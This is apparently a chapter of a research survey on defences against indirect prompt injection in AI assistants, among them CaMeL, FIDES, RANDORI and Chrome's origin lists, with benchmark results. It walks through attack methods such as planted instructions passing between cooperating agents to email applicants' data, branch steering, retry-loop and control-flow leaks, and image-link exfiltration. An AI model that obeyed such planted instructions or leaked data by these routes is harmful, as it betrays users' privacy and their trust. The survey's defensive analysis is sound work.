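The overall figures don't show how much of CaMeL's protection comes from fixing the plan in advance and how much from the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested this by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. They also tested their own system, RANDORI. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

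| System and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Turning the policies on stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. There were only 16 different tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 to 27 percentage points either way.

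In these figures, the policies' benefits look small next to their drawbacks, partly because the plan alone was enough to stop most of the attacks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, a program that only summarises recent payments cannot send money, whatever the payment descriptions contain. In the other 47 combinations, the plan included what the attacker needed. The request about Dana's document resembles those 47, because its program already sends an email.

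AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced the success rate to zero by having another model remove suspicious text from each tool's output, while still completing 74.1% of the tasks. They conclude that simple methods can saturate the existing benchmarks, which also contain bugs and flawed measures of success. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their adapted version of AgentDojo with no added defence, but they warn against treating this as general immunity. A determined attacker might well get past a model that filters text, as attackers got past the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but rewording an email would not get past a policy that compares a recipient with a list of permitted readers.

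Some of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks were unavoidable under its policies. Like FIDES, it has to block banking tasks that tell the assistant to act on the contents of a file. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a system that enforces comparable rules in another programming language. TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7.

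### Writing the policies

Someone has to write a policy for every tool that could do harm and keep it up to date. AgentDojo's four simulated environments have 74 tools, counting each environment separately, and a company's copilot may have many more through its connectors. Willison reports that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving actions. He says that despite two decades of involvement in application security, he has trouble working out the access rules for Amazon's cloud services, and he hopes for well-chosen defaults.

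For a copilot, administrators or the vendor could write most of the rules, and file permissions could supply many of the lists of permitted readers. But someone would still have to define exceptions, such as letting a salesperson quote list prices to customers.

A policy also depends on the interpreter's tags being correct. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into text written in the program, the interpreter treated the value as trusted. Programs routinely insert values this way, for instance to put a customer's name in a greeting.

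They also found that the interpreter could lose track of a secret that affects which lines of the program run. Suppose a program has two public variables, `rich` and `tmp`, both set to true:

1. If the account balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is still true, the program sends an email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as depending on the balance. The program then sends the email, which reveals to the recipient that the balance is above the threshold. An outsider cannot normally write the program, so an attack would need the privileged model to produce one with this structure. The untracked text insertion seems more likely to matter in practice.

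Another leak came from the code around the interpreter. If a policy stops a program, CaMeL can have the privileged model write another and try again. An attempt's success or failure can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could extract an entire secret, because nothing tracks information passing through the retry loop.

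### RANDORI and checks before execution

RANDORI, the system in the last two rows of the banking table, addresses these gaps with an interpreter whose tracking rules Garby and colleagues proved sound with software-checked proofs. It also moves the repeated attempts to a practice stage, where the planning model tests and corrects its program on invented data. Only the finished program runs on the user's real data.

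RANDORI completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because the planning model can "endorse" an untrusted value in advance, which permits the program to use the value in a sensitive action. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay the bill described in a file, the program can endorse the payment details. Without endorsement, RANDORI's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

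In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this an attack that data-flow tracking cannot prevent, since the user had told the assistant to trust the file. Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier excluded the same attack from CaMeL's threat model.

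CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, keeps CaMeL's interpreter but checks the whole program before any of it runs. It translates the program into a map of every route the program could take, and a verification tool searches the map for a route that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planning model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the program. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to a rule such as "every incident ticket the program opens must eventually be closed".

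Checking a program before it runs saves time and model calls, but the check cannot use values the program has not yet obtained. One of CaMeLoT's example rules forbids sending a direct message to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. A similar rule for email would reject the program for Dana's document even when her email is honest, because the address comes from the email either way. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore leave rules that depend on particular values or readers to CaMeL, which checks them during execution.

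### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent delegated work to a database agent and a messaging agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address:

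1. The database agent returned the records. Its planning model never read them.
2. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise the records. The planted instruction survived in the summary.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary into a written request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction. It added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

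The researchers had not switched on any CaMeL policies, so nothing checked the recipient of that email.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions but cannot read the second part, which holds anything obtained from a tool as named values. The interpreter blocks any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The values keep their tags, so each agent's policies still apply.

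Across five models in the adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL involved text that crossed from one agent to another. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85, so better planners may recover some of the lost usefulness.

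Planning is harder for small models, which may struggle to write a correct program. *CapLite* (2026) proposes a defence for such models that does not rely on them to write security artifacts.

### Plans that cannot adapt

A CaMeL program can contain branches, such as sending one reply if a customer's email asks for a price and another if it reports a fault. The email can influence which branch runs but cannot add a new one. The planning model has to cover every situation that matters in advance, because it cannot read the email and revise the program.

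Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested this approach on agents that operate ordinary applications by looking at the screen. Such an agent has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and pages that load differently. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the screen-based programs averaged 41.1 and 39.7. About half of each screen-based program was fallback steps that did not run. The approach retained at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models.

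Extra branches also give an attacker more options. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, they disguised an advertisement as a notice about cookies. The program already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site without any instruction having changed the plan.

In Garby and colleagues' tests, one banking task told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. To cover every possible instruction, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could select any of them. With CaMeL's policies off, this let attacks through in two runs. The planning model never read the file, but its program gave the file's author almost as much control as if it had.

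Benchmarks with predictable tasks make this limitation look smaller. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change more as the agent works than AgentDojo's do. On AgentDojo, most of the defended agents completed more than half of their tasks under attack, at least about as many as unprotected GPT-4o. On the new tasks, GPT-4o completed far fewer with each defence tested on it than it did unprotected.

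### Six design patterns

Splitting an assistant into two models is one of six patterns in the 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. All six patterns limit what the assistant can do so that, once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests the developers did not foresee |
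| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Steps that depend on what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Connections between documents, and details the value cannot express |
| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text only by name | Planning based on what the text contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Situations the program did not anticipate |
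| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the intermediate step did not keep |

The most restrictive pattern is also the safest. A customer service assistant that can only show the last order or open the password settings never reads retrieved text, so instructions in that text cannot affect it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that this restriction would remove most of the benefit of using a language model in an assistant that searches a user's files.

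A fixed plan allows more, but attacks can still use the permitted tools. If a file assistant has committed only to finding and moving files, a hostile document could make it find confidential ones and move them to a public drive. A fixed plan can also make an assistant less thorough. An assistant that answers questions from a database normally runs another query if the first results are insufficient, but it cannot do this if it never sees them.

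Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect fixed plans to limit email and calendar assistants very little, because untrusted text should rarely determine which actions they take. Costa and colleagues' finding that 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks have fixed steps supports this. The remaining danger is in the content of the emails the assistant sends.

### Answers written from both kinds of text

One example request in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper is to reply to an email with the information its sender wants, drawing on the user's recent mail. The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox, write a reply and send it. But the quarantined model that writes the reply has to read the outsider's email together with the user's private messages. A hostile email could make it include extra information, perhaps encoded in invisible characters, so that even a careful user would approve the draft.

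CaMeL can block that reply if its tags are accurate. The text depends on private messages that the sender is not allowed to read, so a policy that checks who may read the text would block it. The policy would also block an honest reply, because the tags apply to the whole text and do not show which words came from which message. The user would then have to approve the draft, and she might not notice the hidden characters.

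A policy on who can read data would not protect the briefing for a client call, because the employee is allowed to read everything in it. If the client's email made the model leave out an internal warning, every value would still have the right type and every tool call would follow the plan.

EchoLeak would also have fitted an ordinary plan, in which the program searches the employee's data, gives the passages to the quarantined model and displays its answer. A policy that covered only tools such as `send_email` would, like ScopeGate, have missed the image in that answer.

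Willison addressed this danger in his 2023 proposal, writing that a model exposed to both untrusted content and private data should not be able to produce links or images that point to external sites, except approved ones that cannot pass the data on. The Teams relay that EchoLeak used was on Microsoft's list of permitted servers but would have failed that condition.

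## Labelling data and checking where it flows

When a copilot writes a reply using both an outsider's email and the user's private messages, one model must read both. The copilot can still record what the model read and check that record before the reply goes anywhere. This approach, called information-flow control, attaches labels to data, carries them through as software combines it, and checks them at every sink. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s.

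CaMeL's tags are one form of data labelling, but they require the planning model to write a program in advance. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data in assistants that choose one step at a time.

Each item of data gets two labels. The integrity label records who could have influenced the item, often simply as "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label records who may read it. If a model produces a text z from items x and y, Costa and colleagues label it as follows:

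integrity of z = the lower of the integrity of x and the integrity of y

readers of z = readers of x ∩ readers of y

A same-origin policy for passages would need the second rule. The integrity label adds a warning that someone may have manipulated the text, which a list of readers cannot provide.

### An email, a wiki page and a personnel file

Suppose an outside benefits adviser emails an HR manager a new insurance offer, and she asks her copilot whether it would cover an employee's parental leave. The copilot retrieves the offer, the leave policy on the staff wiki, and the employee's personnel file.

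| | Who could have written it | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External email | The adviser | Untrusted | HR manager, adviser |
| Staff wiki page | Any employee | Trusted | All employees |
| Personnel file | HR manager, payroll officer | Trusted | HR manager, payroll officer |
| All three together | The adviser or any employee | Untrusted | HR manager |

Once the model has read all three, the copilot has to treat the model's output as untrusted. It also has to show that output only to the HR manager, because the adviser isn't allowed to read the file and the payroll officer isn't allowed to read the email.

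Labelling the wiki "trusted" means trusting every employee, including one who hides instructions in a page. A company that doesn't want to can instead label each source with the list of people who could have written it. When the copilot uses several sources, the result's label is the union of their lists, because anyone who could have written one of the sources could have influenced the result.

The copilot may show its answer on the HR manager's screen, since she is a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check labels only before tool calls. But the adviser's email could have made the answer misleading, so a careful copilot would tell her that the answer draws on an outsider's text.

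If the answer includes an image from an outside host, with details from the personnel file in the image's address, loading the image would send those details to whoever runs the host. They aren't a permitted reader, so the copilot should not load it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating a link to any host not on an approved list as a public channel. The list must leave out relays such as the Teams and Bing services used in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

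If the HR manager asks the copilot to save the answer in a folder that she and four colleagues can open, the copilot can work out who would newly see the data:

people who would gain access = people who can open the folder − permitted readers

The subtraction leaves her four colleagues, so the copilot should refuse or ask her, even though the data would stay inside the company. Microsoft's prototype for Teams does the same subtraction with the members of a channel and lists the people left over in its request for approval.

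Even a folder that only she and the payroll officer can open would fail this check, because he isn't allowed to read the adviser's email. The folder would pass if the copilot had not retrieved the email. The adviser probably wouldn't mind the payroll officer seeing the offer, but the email's label doesn't record that.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, uses a more lenient rule that lets data out if every recipient may read it or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. The HR manager could then save a note based on the wiki page and the personnel file in the five-person folder without a prompt. The rule assumes that she meant to share the note. If the model misinterpreted her request and chose the wrong folder, the labels would not prevent the mistake.

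### How FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the plan

In the three-document example, a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted, and the copilot can then take no action that requires trusted input. FIDES postpones this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If the HR manager asks it to send the terms of the adviser's offer to the payroll officer, FIDES could proceed like this:

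1. The planning model calls the mail tool, which returns the email with a label on each field.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the planner's context. The date can stay visible if the mail system vouches for it. The subject and body are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner has a separate model without tools extract the terms from the body. FIDES stores the reply in a new variable, with the combined label of everything that model read.
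4. The planner calls the sending tool with the payroll officer's address and the name of the new variable. FIDES inserts the text, checks the labels and sends the message.

In the last step, the policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. The adviser's email could therefore change the message's wording but not the recipient's address.

FIDES also lets the planner open a variable and read it, which CaMeL does not allow. The planner's context then takes on the variable's label, and FIDES blocks any later action that requires trusted input.

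Often the planner needs only a small fact, such as what kind of request an email contains. It can make the separate model choose from a fixed list, and FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text from the same email. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among 16 categories passes at most

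log₂ 16 = 4 bits per call

Four bits are too few to hold a planted instruction, but the limit applies to each call. Thirty calls can pass 120 bits, enough for a random 20-character password made of digits and upper- and lower-case letters, which holds about 119. When FIDES combines two yes-or-no answers, it still labels the result as a yes-or-no answer, so a developer who wanted to limit the total would have to count the calls separately.

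The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm. If one of the 16 categories makes the copilot forward the email to the whole company, an attacker needs only one call. Developers have to make sure every option is acceptable even if an outsider picks it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and adding the label checks reduced it to zero. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

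| | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary assistant with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Label checks alone also stopped every attack, but they halved the number of completed tasks. FIDES recovered some of the loss, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. It completed 68% of the travel tasks, and using variables alone lowered the overall completion rate by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for GPT-4o. The extra model calls also make FIDES slower and more expensive to run, and Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make it efficient.

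Hiding text can also make an assistant act on too little information. One banking task asked it to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were hidden in variables. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the variables. FIDES allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

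The test favoured FIDES in two respects. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack could come from a mislabelled source, although mislabelling is a serious risk in a real mailbox. They also did not count attacks that changed only the text of a result, without altering the assistant's actions or breaking confidentiality. This would exclude, for example, a supplier's email that makes a copilot leave an internal memo out of a comparison. The researchers did not use FIDES's option to limit the separate model to a fixed list of answers, because most of the tasks didn't need it.

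### Labels that spread

Over a long session, a model's context accumulates the restrictions on everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. One unnecessary step can start it. In a Slack task that named the channel to use, the FIDES planner listed all the channels anyway, which lowered the integrity of its context.

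Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues, that looks for a smaller set of messages leading to a similar answer, then has the model answer again from those messages alone. If the wiki page is enough to answer the HR manager's question, the new answer can go to all employees, because the model wrote it without the personnel file. The choice of messages may still reveal something about the ones left out, but much less than the full context would.

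*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes approximate labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each source. These labels would be less restrictive, but a system that relies on estimates can no longer guarantee that private data stays private. It may be better to keep unneeded text out of the copilot's context.

### Influence without copying

FIDES tracks data that the copilot passes from one step to another, but not what an observer could infer from the steps themselves. Suppose the copilot opens a public web page about redundancy pay only when a personnel file mentions redundancy. The request contains nothing from the file, but the owner of the page could infer from the visit that the file mentions redundancy.

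Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and call their guarantee explicit secrecy. A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would require that private data have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. In practice, under that guarantee, an assistant that had read a private file could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. Web browsers and phone software make the same compromise as FIDES.

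This compromise may be worse for language models. Garby and colleagues argue that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are when text can change what an assistant does. They also argue that leaks through control can be made efficient. For example, an attacker who could make the copilot choose which of 16 public pages to visit would get four bits from each visit.

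Other researchers try to track influence as well as copying. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call, and NeuroTaint, which follows influence through both the model and the ordinary code around it. Such tracking can only infer influence inside a model, because the output doesn't show which passage led to which word.

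### Old mail, forwarded mail and missing labels

The checks depend on accurate labels, and a company's existing data has few usable ones. For email, Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. This can be too strict, because someone may have since shared the message more widely.

Errors in the integrity label are more dangerous. A copilot that relied on the sender's address would trust a stranger's message once a colleague had forwarded it. It would also trust the stranger's attachment if she saved it to a team site, where it would look like any other company file. Older messages may have no record from which to correct the label.

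In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, Microsoft warns that the version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a set of tools for building agents, treats data as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label its source. This is the least safe default for both labels, and Microsoft is asking developers whether to make it stricter. In *Information-flow control*, Microsoft describes a better default for tools that come with hints but no labels, which treats anything from the outside world as untrusted and anything that requires a sign-in as private.

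Labels can also be too coarse. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation lists three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. A personnel file and a merger plan could both be labelled private, although different people are allowed to read them. The labels would stop a copilot from posting either document publicly, but not from sending the merger plan to the payroll officer.

### Who may relax a label

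Strict labels would block much ordinary work, so every system needs exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes endorsement, which RANDORI uses for untrusted values, from declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data. A company that lets its copilot quote the £400 list price to customers declassifies that figure.

Kolluri and colleagues built the planner PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It has access to the labels and policies, must justify opening a variable, and can ask the user to endorse the contents. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The table shows how often each type of assistant needed approval on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

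| | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary assistant with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of labels because they compared systems that could not ask for approval with unprotected assistants whose actions a person would, in practice, have to approve. This is a fair point, and it strengthens the case for labels in office work, where constant prompts lead people to approve actions without reading them.

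The experiment had no human participants. The researchers instead assumed users would approve every harmless action and stop every attack. Real users are less careful, and the remaining prompts concern the hardest cases. Endorsing an email is also riskier than approving one action, because any instruction hidden in the email becomes trusted too.

PRUDENTIA requests approval for each release of private data instead of offering declassification, because whether to release the data depends too much on the situation. The person who approves a release may still lack the authority to do so. The HR manager can read the personnel file, but company rules may not allow her to show it to the adviser, and her approval shouldn't change that. For such data, the copilot would need information about who can authorise a release as well as who can read the data.

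Some designs let a model make the decision. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), before a text goes to an unknown recipient, a model compares it with all the private records that may have contributed to it. The records should help the model notice paraphrases and coded references that a filter on the outgoing text alone would miss. The model can still make mistakes, and a hostile email might influence it through the text it judges. Costa and colleagues mention a similar shortcut, trusting a document after a classifier finds no injection in it. Adaptive attacks have beaten such classifiers too often for this to be safe.

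### What a workplace copilot would need

FIDES labels data when a tool returns it. A copilot that searches years of mail, files and chats would need labels much earlier, in the index. The index would have to store where each passage came from, who could have written it and who is allowed to read it. One label per item wouldn't be enough, since a single email can contain a colleague's note above forwarded text from a stranger.

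The copilot could then use the labels when it chooses passages. For the HR manager's question, it could put the wiki page and the personnel file in the main context and send the adviser's email to a separate model that returns only the price and the length of cover. If she asked only about the leave policy, it could leave out the personnel file, whose label would otherwise restrict the answer. Choosing passages this way would sometimes rank a less relevant passage higher because its label was less restrictive, which might make the answers worse.

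Labels also have to last beyond a single answer. The chat history should keep the combined label of everything the model has read. Otherwise, an attacker's text could affect the next answer as if the user had written it. Long-term memory needs the same labelling. Microsoft reports that companies have embedded prompts in links to influence what AI assistants remember and which sources they recommend. This shows that outsiders try to plant text in assistants' memories outside the laboratory, although it isn't data theft.

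A file that the copilot creates also needs both labels. In the attack on Copilot for Word, the copilot copied hidden instructions from a source document into a new one that had a trusted colleague's name on it. An integrity label that stayed with the text would have marked the new document as untrusted.

Finally, the copilot has to check labels wherever data can leave, including displayed images, links, tool calls, saved files and code that it runs. In ReLeak's attack through saved files, Microsoft's own servers sent the data out minutes after the conversation, so a check on the answer would have come too early to stop it. The services that process saved files would have to read the label and refuse to send data to an outside server whose owner may not read it.

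### What Microsoft says it deploys

In July 2025 Microsoft described its defences against indirect prompt injection as a combination of spotlighting, classifiers, fixed rules that block known ways of exfiltrating data, and user approval. It listed FIDES as research.

By 2026 Microsoft had added FIDES to products for developers as an opt-in experiment. It is available in the Agent Framework and in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant that runs in a text terminal. GitHub's MCP server can mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both is not allowed to post publicly, which would have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. FIDES does not yet cover all of Copilot CLI's tools, and it would presumably trust a stranger's text that someone had pasted into a private repository.

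Microsoft 365 Copilot has some of the same elements. The table compares them with what full labelling would require.

| Part of the copilot | Full labelling | Microsoft 365 Copilot, as Microsoft describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Index and search | Writers and readers of each passage | Leaves out items the user may not open |
| Outsiders' text | Kept apart from private data or tracked | Injection classifiers and an optional block on outside email |
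| Chats | Combined label carried into the next question | Retention rules and audit logs |
| Answers and new files | Both labels | Sensitivity labels inherited from the sources |
| Actions that send data | Recipients compared with permitted readers | User approval, data-loss rules and fewer ways out |

Inherited sensitivity labels come closest to information-flow control. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Copilot passes these labels from the content it uses to the answers and files it produces. The labels cover confidentiality but not integrity, so they don't mark an answer as based on an attacker's email. They also work only if someone has labelled the sources.

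The block on outside email is the only listed control that acts on who sent a message. It is off by default, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators. Office 365 IT Pros points out that turning it on may change the answers users get to the same question.

Detection, by contrast, is often on by default. For customers with Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 subscriptions, Microsoft's email security service has automatically quarantined messages it confidently identifies as prompt injections since early July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says that Copilot also ignores planted instructions once it has detected an attack. Neither measure helps with a message classified as harmless, such as the EchoLeak email or the notice about the auditors' new address.

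### Chrome's limits on origins

Google's published design for Gemini in Chrome restricts where data can flow but does not label each item. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the browser keeps two lists of web origins for each task. The agent may only read from origins on the first list, but may also act on those on the second. If the user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be on the first list and the shop on the second. Chrome would not show the model an advertisement from any other origin.

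Before the agent visits a new origin, a separate model that has not seen any web content decides whether the visit is relevant to the task. A similar model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews a short description of each proposed action and can veto it. The critic would probably stop an unrelated purchase, but it might well approve sending the accounts to a false address for the auditors, because that looks like what the user asked for.

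Chrome also lets the model write only known, public addresses, so the model cannot add private data to them. This would block the image address used in EchoLeak. An attacker who could see which page the model opened could still learn a little from that choice, as in ZombieAgent.

The first version kept only the design's list of origins on which the agent may act. Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tightening them. Parker writes that Google measures how often simulated attacks succeed after each change, but he gives no figures.

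Chrome's lists suit tasks that move between websites. Like INTACT, they would do less for a mailbox, because all of its messages come from one origin. Once that origin is on the list, Chrome lets the model read every message. Checking who may receive a particular message would need a label on that message.
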